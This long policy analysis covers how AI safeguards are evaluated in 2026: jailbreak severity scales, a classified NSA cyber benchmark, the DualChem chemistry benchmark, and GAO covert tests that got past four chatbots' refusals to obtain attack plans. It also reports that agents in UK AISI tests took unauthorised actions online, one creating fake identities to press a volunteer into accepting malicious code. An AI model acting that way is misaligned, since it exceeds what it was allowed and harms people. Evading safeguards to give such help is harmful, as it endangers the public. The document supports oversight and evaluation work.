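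Discoverability, by contrast, tends to rise over time as more people learn of a technique. A jailbreak might start out secret with a high capability gain, and end up widely known but offering nothing new. A rating is therefore of little use without its date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison. An institute that wants to track safeguards over several years could also keep the 2026 tools as a fixed reference and publish a second rating against them.

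### CNAS's alternative

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It also has four axes, but it doesn't assign points or a total score. *Universality* ranges from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields. *Depth* is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. *Unlocks* are the dangerous content or abilities the jailbreak releases, and *diffusion* is how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

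| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or targets does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it survive a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

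Depth is the most useful axis that CNAS adds, because it would separate UK AISI's early success with single questions to Fable 5 from its later, partial success with longer tasks. Anthropic's draft touches on this under breadth, where it says a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But a technique could get answers to single questions on many subjects and still fail at the second step of any real attack. CNAS's axes also apply to biological and other misuse, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

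CNAS wants the government to run the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, would meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a standing process for handling new jailbreaks. For each reported jailbreak, staff would reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on other developers' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what they could safely make public. Depending on the rating, the response might be a patch, a deeper repair, a check on users' identities or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their systems.

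Under this process, government staff would have produced the missing evidence in June by trying Amazon's technique on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 themselves, rather than leaving Anthropic to do it and report the result. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, made a related criticism when the controls ended. CyberScoop reports that he saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's AI policy.

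Speed would have been a problem for a standing process, though. The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, while Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Such a process would need a temporary, easily reversed measure for the first few days. For instance, the government might ask a developer to send all security-related requests to an older model while government staff reproduce the attack. In this case, Fable 5 would have remained available for everything else.

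### Who should assign the ratings

Both schemes depend on judgement. Two careful raters might differ by one point on each of Anthropic's axes, and so by four points in total. The CNAS scheme avoids that false precision because it has no points, but officials could read the same four descriptions and still disagree on whether to patch a model or shut it down. Before anyone relies on either scheme, several teams could separately rate the same 20 jailbreaks and publish how often they agreed. Where they disagreed, the axis probably needs clearer wording.

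Resilient Cyber warns that a jailbreak rating leaves out the tools and data that a particular system can reach, so whoever runs the system must add that information. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale, has a similar limit. A CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. For years, US agencies still set their repair deadlines largely by these scores, but the federal cyber security agency has now replaced those rules with a method that considers such facts.

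A scale owned by the companies whose models it rates also has a credibility problem. Anthropic's rule gives some protection by stopping a developer from lowering the level that a bad total produces. But the developer may choose the four scores that make up the total, and one zero for capability gain ends the process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a zero in June, when its newest model was offline.

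Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP take over the work and combine it with OWASP's own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, then at version 0.8. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of the scoring project. Giving the work to CAISI and the NSA, as CNAS proposes, would remove the developer's conflict of interest but introduce others. The officials who rated a jailbreak would answer to the administration that had to defend its response, and much of their work might stay secret.

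Anthropic has promised some of what CNAS asks for. It will give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share its fixes for independent testing. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks count as significant, which is where an outside rating would matter most.

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft, and neither the scale nor CNAS's process is known to have become government policy. The Frontier Model Forum's draft has the same rule on zero capability gain as Anthropic's scale. Anthropic may already be using its own scale, since its claim about jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.1 uses the word "critical", which is the name of the top level. Outsiders could check such a claim only if Anthropic also published the scores on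 each axis and the tools it used for comparison.

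## The classified US benchmark for frontier models

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much Claude Fable 5 would help an attacker who got past its safeguards. On 2 June 2026, a week before the model's release, President Trump had ordered a test of much the same question. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the leading role.

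### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the benchmark. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

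A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

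An earlier draft had a 90-day period. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, which depends on a benchmark it can neither see nor contest. The label creates no legal duty for the developer. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme can become one that companies feel obliged to join, and there were signs of this before the scheme existed. In late June, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit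 new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same week, the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

### A capability test, not a safeguard test

The order calls for an assessment of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It doesn't call for testing how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks, or how easily an attacker can hijack an agent that runs on it. Strengthening a model's safeguards would therefore not change where it stands relative to the threshold.

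Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none for capability tests, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

The results help testers decide which safeguards to test and how hard to attack them. The table gives three invented examples.

| What the model can do with its safeguards off | Safeguard test it needs most |
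|---|---|
| Explain known software flaws but not exploit them | A quick check with public jailbreaks, since a success gives an attacker little |
| Write working attack code for one flaw at a time | An adaptive search for jailbreaks that get answers to single questions |
| Break into a whole company network as an agent | An adaptive search for jailbreaks that survive long tasks, and a test of how soon monitoring catches them |

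Testers can then run the capability benchmark again on the protected model, using the best jailbreak they have found. Suppose the third model completes 60 of 100 attacks with its safeguards off. If it still completes 57 with the jailbreak, the safeguards do almost nothing against anyone with that jailbreak. If it completes only 6, the safeguards still prevent most of the attacks. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it isn't known whether the agencies running the classified benchmark do so.

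### What the government has disclosed

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the White House gave no details about the metrics, how it would report results, or whether it would publish anything. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House also withheld the framework and the date companies would start using it.

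The White House invited several leading developers to a meeting the next day. By the end of that month it was still unclear whether the programme was running. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that his agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations were taking place. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he did not name any participating company or say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

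OpenAI has since confirmed that it took part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process productive but gave no results. The government has published no list of covered models, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra is covered.

#### Open-weight models

At the time of the August meeting, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke the same day about making American open models the world's first choice.

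One practical argument for the exclusion is that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the NSA can download and test them without anyone's permission. But by then everyone else can do the same, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

#### Testing after release

The order doesn't provide for retesting a model after its release. CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI do cover research and testing after deployment, as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. But CAISI doesn't run the classified benchmark, and there is no public evidence that the agencies that run it use those agreements to retest models.

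A model can become more useful to attackers even if its parameters never change, because someone may connect it to better hacking tools or find a better way to divide up the work. A model that fell just short of the threshold in September might therefore cross it in December, and nobody would notice if the NSA had tested it only once.

#### The effect on British testing

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that Cairncross's office asked both companies to withhold their September models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

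If British testers receive models only days before release, or not at all, the public could learn less about safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The classified benchmark would not replace this information, because it measures something else and its results are secret.

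### Why the older cyber tests stopped working

The agencies could not simply have adopted an existing public benchmark. Most earlier tests set isolated tasks, such as solving a staged hacking puzzle or finding a software flaw that someone had already fixed, and leading models have largely saturated them. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, called public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and said his company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells continuous red teaming, so it gains if customers distrust fixed tests, but the article also cites a similar warning from Stanford's AI Index.

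Short tasks can also hide large differences between models. Suppose model A completes 95% of them and model B 99%. On a test with 40 tasks, their scores would differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be luck. But if a real attack takes 20 steps of the same difficulty and fails if any step fails, model A would succeed 36% of the time (0.95^20) and model B 82% (0.99^20). Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so these figures are only a guide, but testing whole attacks would reveal a difference that short tasks miss.

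Newer benchmarks therefore use longer and more realistic operations. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released one in June that includes taking control of a computer remotely and reaching a restricted network. Slater would also measure how much effort or money an attack takes. This would help the NSA set a threshold, since many more people can afford an attack that costs $50 in computing time than one that costs $500,000.

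An agent that is good at breaking into networks may also break out of a realistic test. Nextgov/FCW reports that agents in UK AISI's tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One created fake identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Testing on a classified network with no internet connection would reduce this risk, but it would also make the target less realistic.

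### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI published *DualChem*, a benchmark with public results and private questions. The government chose the subject, and Scale built the benchmark with CAISI, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the first benchmark from a research agreement the two announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

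DualChem has 600 held-out chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and *dual-use*, unlike those in earlier tests built from openly harmful requests. An honest chemist might ask a dual-use question, but the answer could also help someone make something dangerous.

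Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. Those scores are high enough to matter, but a novice might not be able to tell which answers were wrong, whereas an expert could correct them. If a project depended on five answers and each had an independent 50% chance of being right, all five would be right only 3% of the time. At 67%, the chance would be about 14%. DualChem grades the answers but not what a person can accomplish with them, so it is indirect evidence of how much a model helps.

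More surprisingly, the models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. This isn't always a mistake, because most people who ask such questions have good reasons. But the researchers expected a model to refuse more often when it rated the risk as high and the benefit as low, and they found no such pattern. To use invented numbers, a sensible model might answer 95 of 100 questions that it rated as low-risk and useful, but only 20 of 100 that it rated as dangerous and of little use. If it answered 85 of each, its ratings would have no effect on how often it refused.

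To fix this, a developer would have to improve the models' ratings as well as train the models to act on them, because the ratings often differed considerably from the experts'. A model that acted on its current ratings would refuse some harmless questions and answer some dangerous ones.

| | Classified cyber benchmark | DualChem |
|---|---|---|
| Developed by | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Scale AI with CAISSI |
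| Number of test items | Secret | 600 |
| Models tested | No list published | About 30 |
| Results | None published | Overall findings published |
| Test items | Classified | Held out |

### What CAISI stopped publishing, and when

Scale announced DualChem when CAISI was publishing very little itself. The *Wall Street Journal*'s original report of the halt appears in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order Trump had signed the week before. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) gives the article's date as 9 June, so the instruction probably came in the first days of that month.

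During the halt in publication, CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, and it still published two assessments of Chinese models in July. The halt continued after the framework was completed in August, when Congress began to ask about it. On 8 November, the Associated Press still reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

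In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, officials had CAISI take down the web page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the reports do not mention any cancellation of the agreements themselves.

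Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST took over as acting head and still held both posts in November. By October, the centre had its new name, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

The Associated Press also reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the centre's findings. Others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

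It's harder to say why the NSA rather than CAISI got the leading role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) mentions a dispute in May between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should evaluate models. The need for secrecy doesn't fully explain the choice, because CAISI's agreements already allowed testing in classified settings. In August, OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cyber testing.

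### The case for secrecy

A published cyber benchmark would soon lose much of its value, because developers could train on it, as they can on published jailbreaks. If the NSA tests models on real software with flaws that nobody else knows about, attackers could also use the published test items to exploit those flaws. Even a less sensitive set could show foreign governments what the agency can and cannot detect.

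Secrecy also lets the agencies change the test quickly. They can replace a classified test item the day after it stops being useful. Public consultation on each new edition of a benchmark would certainly be slow, although Cairncross exaggerated when he argued in August that any regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours.

### The case against it

An unpublished test can be wrong without anyone outside finding out. Outsiders know that the judge in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark misread nearly 30% of safe answers because MLCommons published its error rates. CAISI's staff had to fix bugs in AgentDojo before relying on it, which they could do because its code was public. The classified benchmark might contain similar faults, and a bad scoring program could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The benchmark might also become saturated, as the public cyber tests did,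 while officials kept trusting it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, with no outside check. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because nobody can now tell why one hospital or power company would qualify and another would not.

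This proposal is the better of the two for fixing errors, because the research centres could catch technical mistakes without making the test public. It would do less about political influence, because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts for the agencies that run the benchmark. They would be independent of the developers but not of the government. An extra review would also take up part of the 30 days, though the Federation considers this manageable.

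None of these reports shows that anyone has altered a test result for political reasons, but the government has conflicting interests. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The agency also wants to use advanced models itself, and Defense One cites reports that it already uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. If the NSA labelled Anthropic's next model, or declined to, an outsider could not tell whether it had based that decision on the score, the dispute or its own needs.

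The agencies could fix much of this problem without revealing any test items by publishing the number and types of tasks, the scores of human experts on them, the error rate of the scoring, and the edition and date of each assessment. Scale published comparable information about DualChem while withholding its questions. In his letter, Senator Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and these details would be a reasonable place to start.

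## The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Developers can decline to submit their models for the classified benchmark, and its results are not public. In spring 2026 the GAO, which works for Congress, tested four commercial chatbots without asking their developers and later published its findings. All four gave investigators information that could help someone carry out a violent attack, according to the GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

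### Covert testing as a method

The GAO has long tested federal agencies covertly. *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) describes a team, created in 2005, that looked for weaknesses at Congress's request without warning the agencies. An investigator might, for example, try to enter a government building with a false pass. If the investigators found a significant and immediate threat to public safety, they stopped the test and alerted law enforcement (GAO, 2007). Afterwards, they told the agency about the operation and shared the results in a *corrective action briefing*.

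The GAO normally reviews government bodies, so its study of private companies' chatbots was unusual. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said this was why the study makes no recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

### Design and result

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, requested the study. The GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. With expert advice, it chose two scenarios: a bombing aimed at killing or injuring many people, and an attack on the power grid aimed at damaging the economy. The agency randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the four A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which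 answers.

The investigators posed as ordinary users, and the developers didn't know about the tests. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. They got past these safeguards with what the GAO calls common techniques, and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. The GAO withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them.

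The 12 hours are an upper limit for all four platforms, so one might have taken two hours and another eleven. The GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The figure is therefore much less precise than those from UK AISI's timed tests. But UK AISI's specialists often had to develop new attacks, while the GAO's investigators succeeded with common ones, which suggests that people with less expertise could have too.

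### What the GAO could and could not see

A covert tester attacks the same product that customers use, with all its usual safeguards running. These include account bans, which OpenAI switched off for UK AISI's testers in 2025.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. The GAO therefore learned a little about how quickly someone who misuses a chatbot loses their account. A suspension that late might prevent the user's next project, but the user would already have the information from this one.

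The type of account may have affected the results. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told the GAO that it does not moderate all accounts the same way, and that the paid American accounts the investigators used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, someone with a free account might have met stronger safeguards. But a subscription is a small obstacle to someone planning a serious attack, so paid accounts were a sensible choice for the test.

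Covert testers can't see the developer's internal records. Two platforms deleted parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the GAO couldn't determine whether this was the work of safety systems or an error. It also couldn't tell whether a monitoring system had flagged an account that a human reviewer had not yet checked. A company that knew whether accounts had been flagged could decide whether to improve its detection or hire more reviewers.

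The GAO also tested each platform only once, so it has no success rates to compare with the roughly 50% that OpenAI disclosed for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

### What four successes in four tests show

If the four tests were independent and had the same success rate, *p*, the chance of four successes would be *p*^4. The lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for *p* is the rate that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/4), or about 40%. A rate of 35% would produce four successes only 1.5% of the time, so it fits the results badly. A rate of 70% would produce them 24% of the time, so the results are compatible with safeguards that hold in three tests out of ten.

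The rate here is for a whole test, in which investigators could send many prompts over several hours, so it doesn't measure how often a single prompt works. It also depends on how long the investigators were willing to keep trying, because a team willing to continue for a month will succeed more often than one that stops after a day.

The assumption that the four tests were independent is doubtful. The same office ran all four, so lessons from one platform may have helped with the next. Chatbots also share weaknesses, as Gray Swan's competition on agent hijacking showed.

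A common success rate is even less likely, since companies put very different amounts of effort into their safeguards and the two scenarios may not be equally well protected. The lower bound changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption about the four tests | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one common success rate | About 40% for every platform |
| Independent, with a different rate for each platform | About 40% for the average, but only 2.5% for any single platform |
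| All succeed or fail together, because of a shared weakness | 2.5% |

In the second row, three platforms might fail every time and the fourth only 3% of the time. All four would then fail in 3% of such studies, which is just often enough for the interval to include that possibility. In the third row, the four tests provide no more evidence than one would.

The GAO's basic finding still holds, because a single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and the investigators had one on each platform. But the results can't be used to rank the platforms, since all four had the same outcome. Even if one had resisted, the reason might have been a harder scenario. Anthropic made these points in its response, and the GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*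 (2026).

Ranking the platforms would require many more tests. Investigators would need about 20 tests of each platform on the same scenario to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 90% of the time. At up to 12 hours a test, that could take 240 hours per platform.

### Few bad answers can be enough

One company told the GAO how its chatbot had handled more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. About a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but pointed out that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

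OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. That would look excellent as an attack success rate per prompt. The GAO counted whether the investigators reached their goal, and on that measure ChatGPT failed its only test. A developer that reported only the rate per prompt would mislead people about how well its product resists a persistent user.

The small number of bad answers also suggests that the problem is hard to fix because much of what goes into a plan is ordinary information, such as a map or a list of public events, which a chatbot can't refuse to give without becoming useless. Under OpenAI's policy, its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the information would be fine in another setting. Walsh doubts the technology can yet work out the motive behind a question.

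### How the GAO judged the plans

The GAO checked the information through research, surveillance of sites and interviews with experts. Walsh told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the devices would work. Experts also told the GAO that the grid attacks would have had an effect. This is better evidence than an automated judge could give, because such a judge may accept an answer that sounds right but would fail in practice.

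Even so, the GAO concluded only that the plans were "largely viable". Some responses contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed a date when the expected event was not taking place. Walsh described the two platforms in the bombing scenario as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts. But only those two platforms proposed exact dates, so one of them must have made the mistake about the event. Walsh may have been referring only to the technical instructions.

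For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and did not test some instructions. The GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, but acknowledges that an actual attack would also depend on factors other than the chatbot. A plan that passes an expert's review can still fail if the attacker is careless or the police intervene.

It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot, because the investigators combined its responses with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. In reply, the GAO pointed to the additional details in its description of the methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

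That reply answers whether ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but OpenAI's objection still matters for judging how much the failure helped. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and an investigator already knows six of them. A complete beginner who got the same answers from the chatbot would have only the other four. To address this, the GAO could mark where each step came from without publishing the steps.

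### No comparison with web search

The GAO did not test how far the investigators would have got with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic objected that without such a baseline, the study couldn't measure *uplift*, or how much a chatbot adds to what a person could do without one. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

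However, the GAO did claim that the chatbots sped up planning. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that the details were "not novel" and that many were available on the internet, but that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours. The GAO measured only the hours, so the time saved is an estimate. It is plausible, since a chatbot can gather scattered facts and answer follow-up questions in seconds.

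A controlled comparison would give one group of people a chatbot and a similar group only a search engine, with the same task and time limit. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. If the chatbot group took 10 hours on average and the search engine group took 200, the chatbot would seriously help attackers, but if the search engine group took 14, better refusals would make little difference. The GAO's result is consistent with either outcome. Severity ratings that measure a jailbreak against existing tools, like the draft scale Anthropic published after Fable 5's withdrawal, need this information.

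The GAO also argues that chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Comparing only time would miss this benefit, so the graders would also need to record new ideas.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) treats a chatbot's refusal as the first of several defences against an attack. How much a failure to refuse matters depends on the other defences, most of which the article describes as unfinished. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions can't obtain materials for its user, so controls on dangerous goods may still stop someone who has a workable plan.

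### What the developers learned and changed

The GAO spoke to officials from all four companies and included their written responses in its report. At least three of the responses are dated October. It is not clear when each company first heard about the tests. If the GAO waited until autumn to tell them, the weaknesses could have gone unfixed all summer without the developers knowing. CAISI, by contrast, immediately told OpenAI about its attack on ChatGPT Agent.

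The companies also seem to have had different amounts of information. OpenAI could rerun the requests behind the 325 responses, but Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings. It asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The GAO had good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but less reason to keep them from a company whose product failed, which needs only the prompts and answers from its own platform.

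All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI listed changes to Grok's training, moderation and configuration, which it said would make such content much harder to obtain. Anthropic described additional protections, and Google noted that the GAO had tested earlier models. These are mostly general improvements of the kind companies make with each release. It isn't clear from their statements whether any company fixed the particular weaknesses the GAO found.

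OpenAI came closest to a retest. It gave the old requests to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. The model also refused the requests that had led to the three bad answers, though three refusals are a very small sample. OpenAI ran this check itself, and the GAO did not verify it.

A replay is also a static test, because it continues with prompts written for the old model's answers even when the new model refuses. An investigator who met a refusal in the spring would have tried something else. To find out whether Astra is harder to misuse, an independent team would have to attack it again with new prompts. The GAO is not publicly known to have done so.

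### The delay before publication

The GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. Homeland Security News Wire identifies the products tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several versions, so their successors can't be counted exactly. But by November, OpenAI had released at least three newer models (GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol), and so had Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1).

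An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). This makes the study poor evidence of how easily someone could misuse the newest chatbots, but the same objection will apply to every covert test that takes months to publish. New models also do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. UK AISI got past those of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released after the GAO's tests.

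Some of the delay was useful. The GAO needed time to consult experts, check the plans and obtain the companies' comments, and Walsh says its staff debated whether to publish at all. But the GAO could inform developers before the public, by briefing each one within days of a successful test. It could then retest the product a month later and publish both results when its review was complete, so readers would learn whether the repairs had worked as well as whether the old version had failed.

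Prompt briefings would not be enough if nobody acted on them. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* describes a GAO review of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. The TSA set up a process in 2015 to deal with security weaknesses, but by the time of the review it had not resolved any of the weaknesses it had identified.

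### The response in Congress

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. On the day the GAO released its report, she promised that one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI safety and called on Congress to pass legislation quickly. She wants companies to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing a model, update those safeguards regularly, and report illegal activity to law enforcement. She is also considering requiring more rigorous safety testing.

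A test before release could reveal that a model gives dangerous answers to common jailbreaks, but not whether the company would notice a persistent attacker among millions of real users and suspend the account in time. If Congress wants to know that, it will need to provide for tests of the live service as well, some unannounced.
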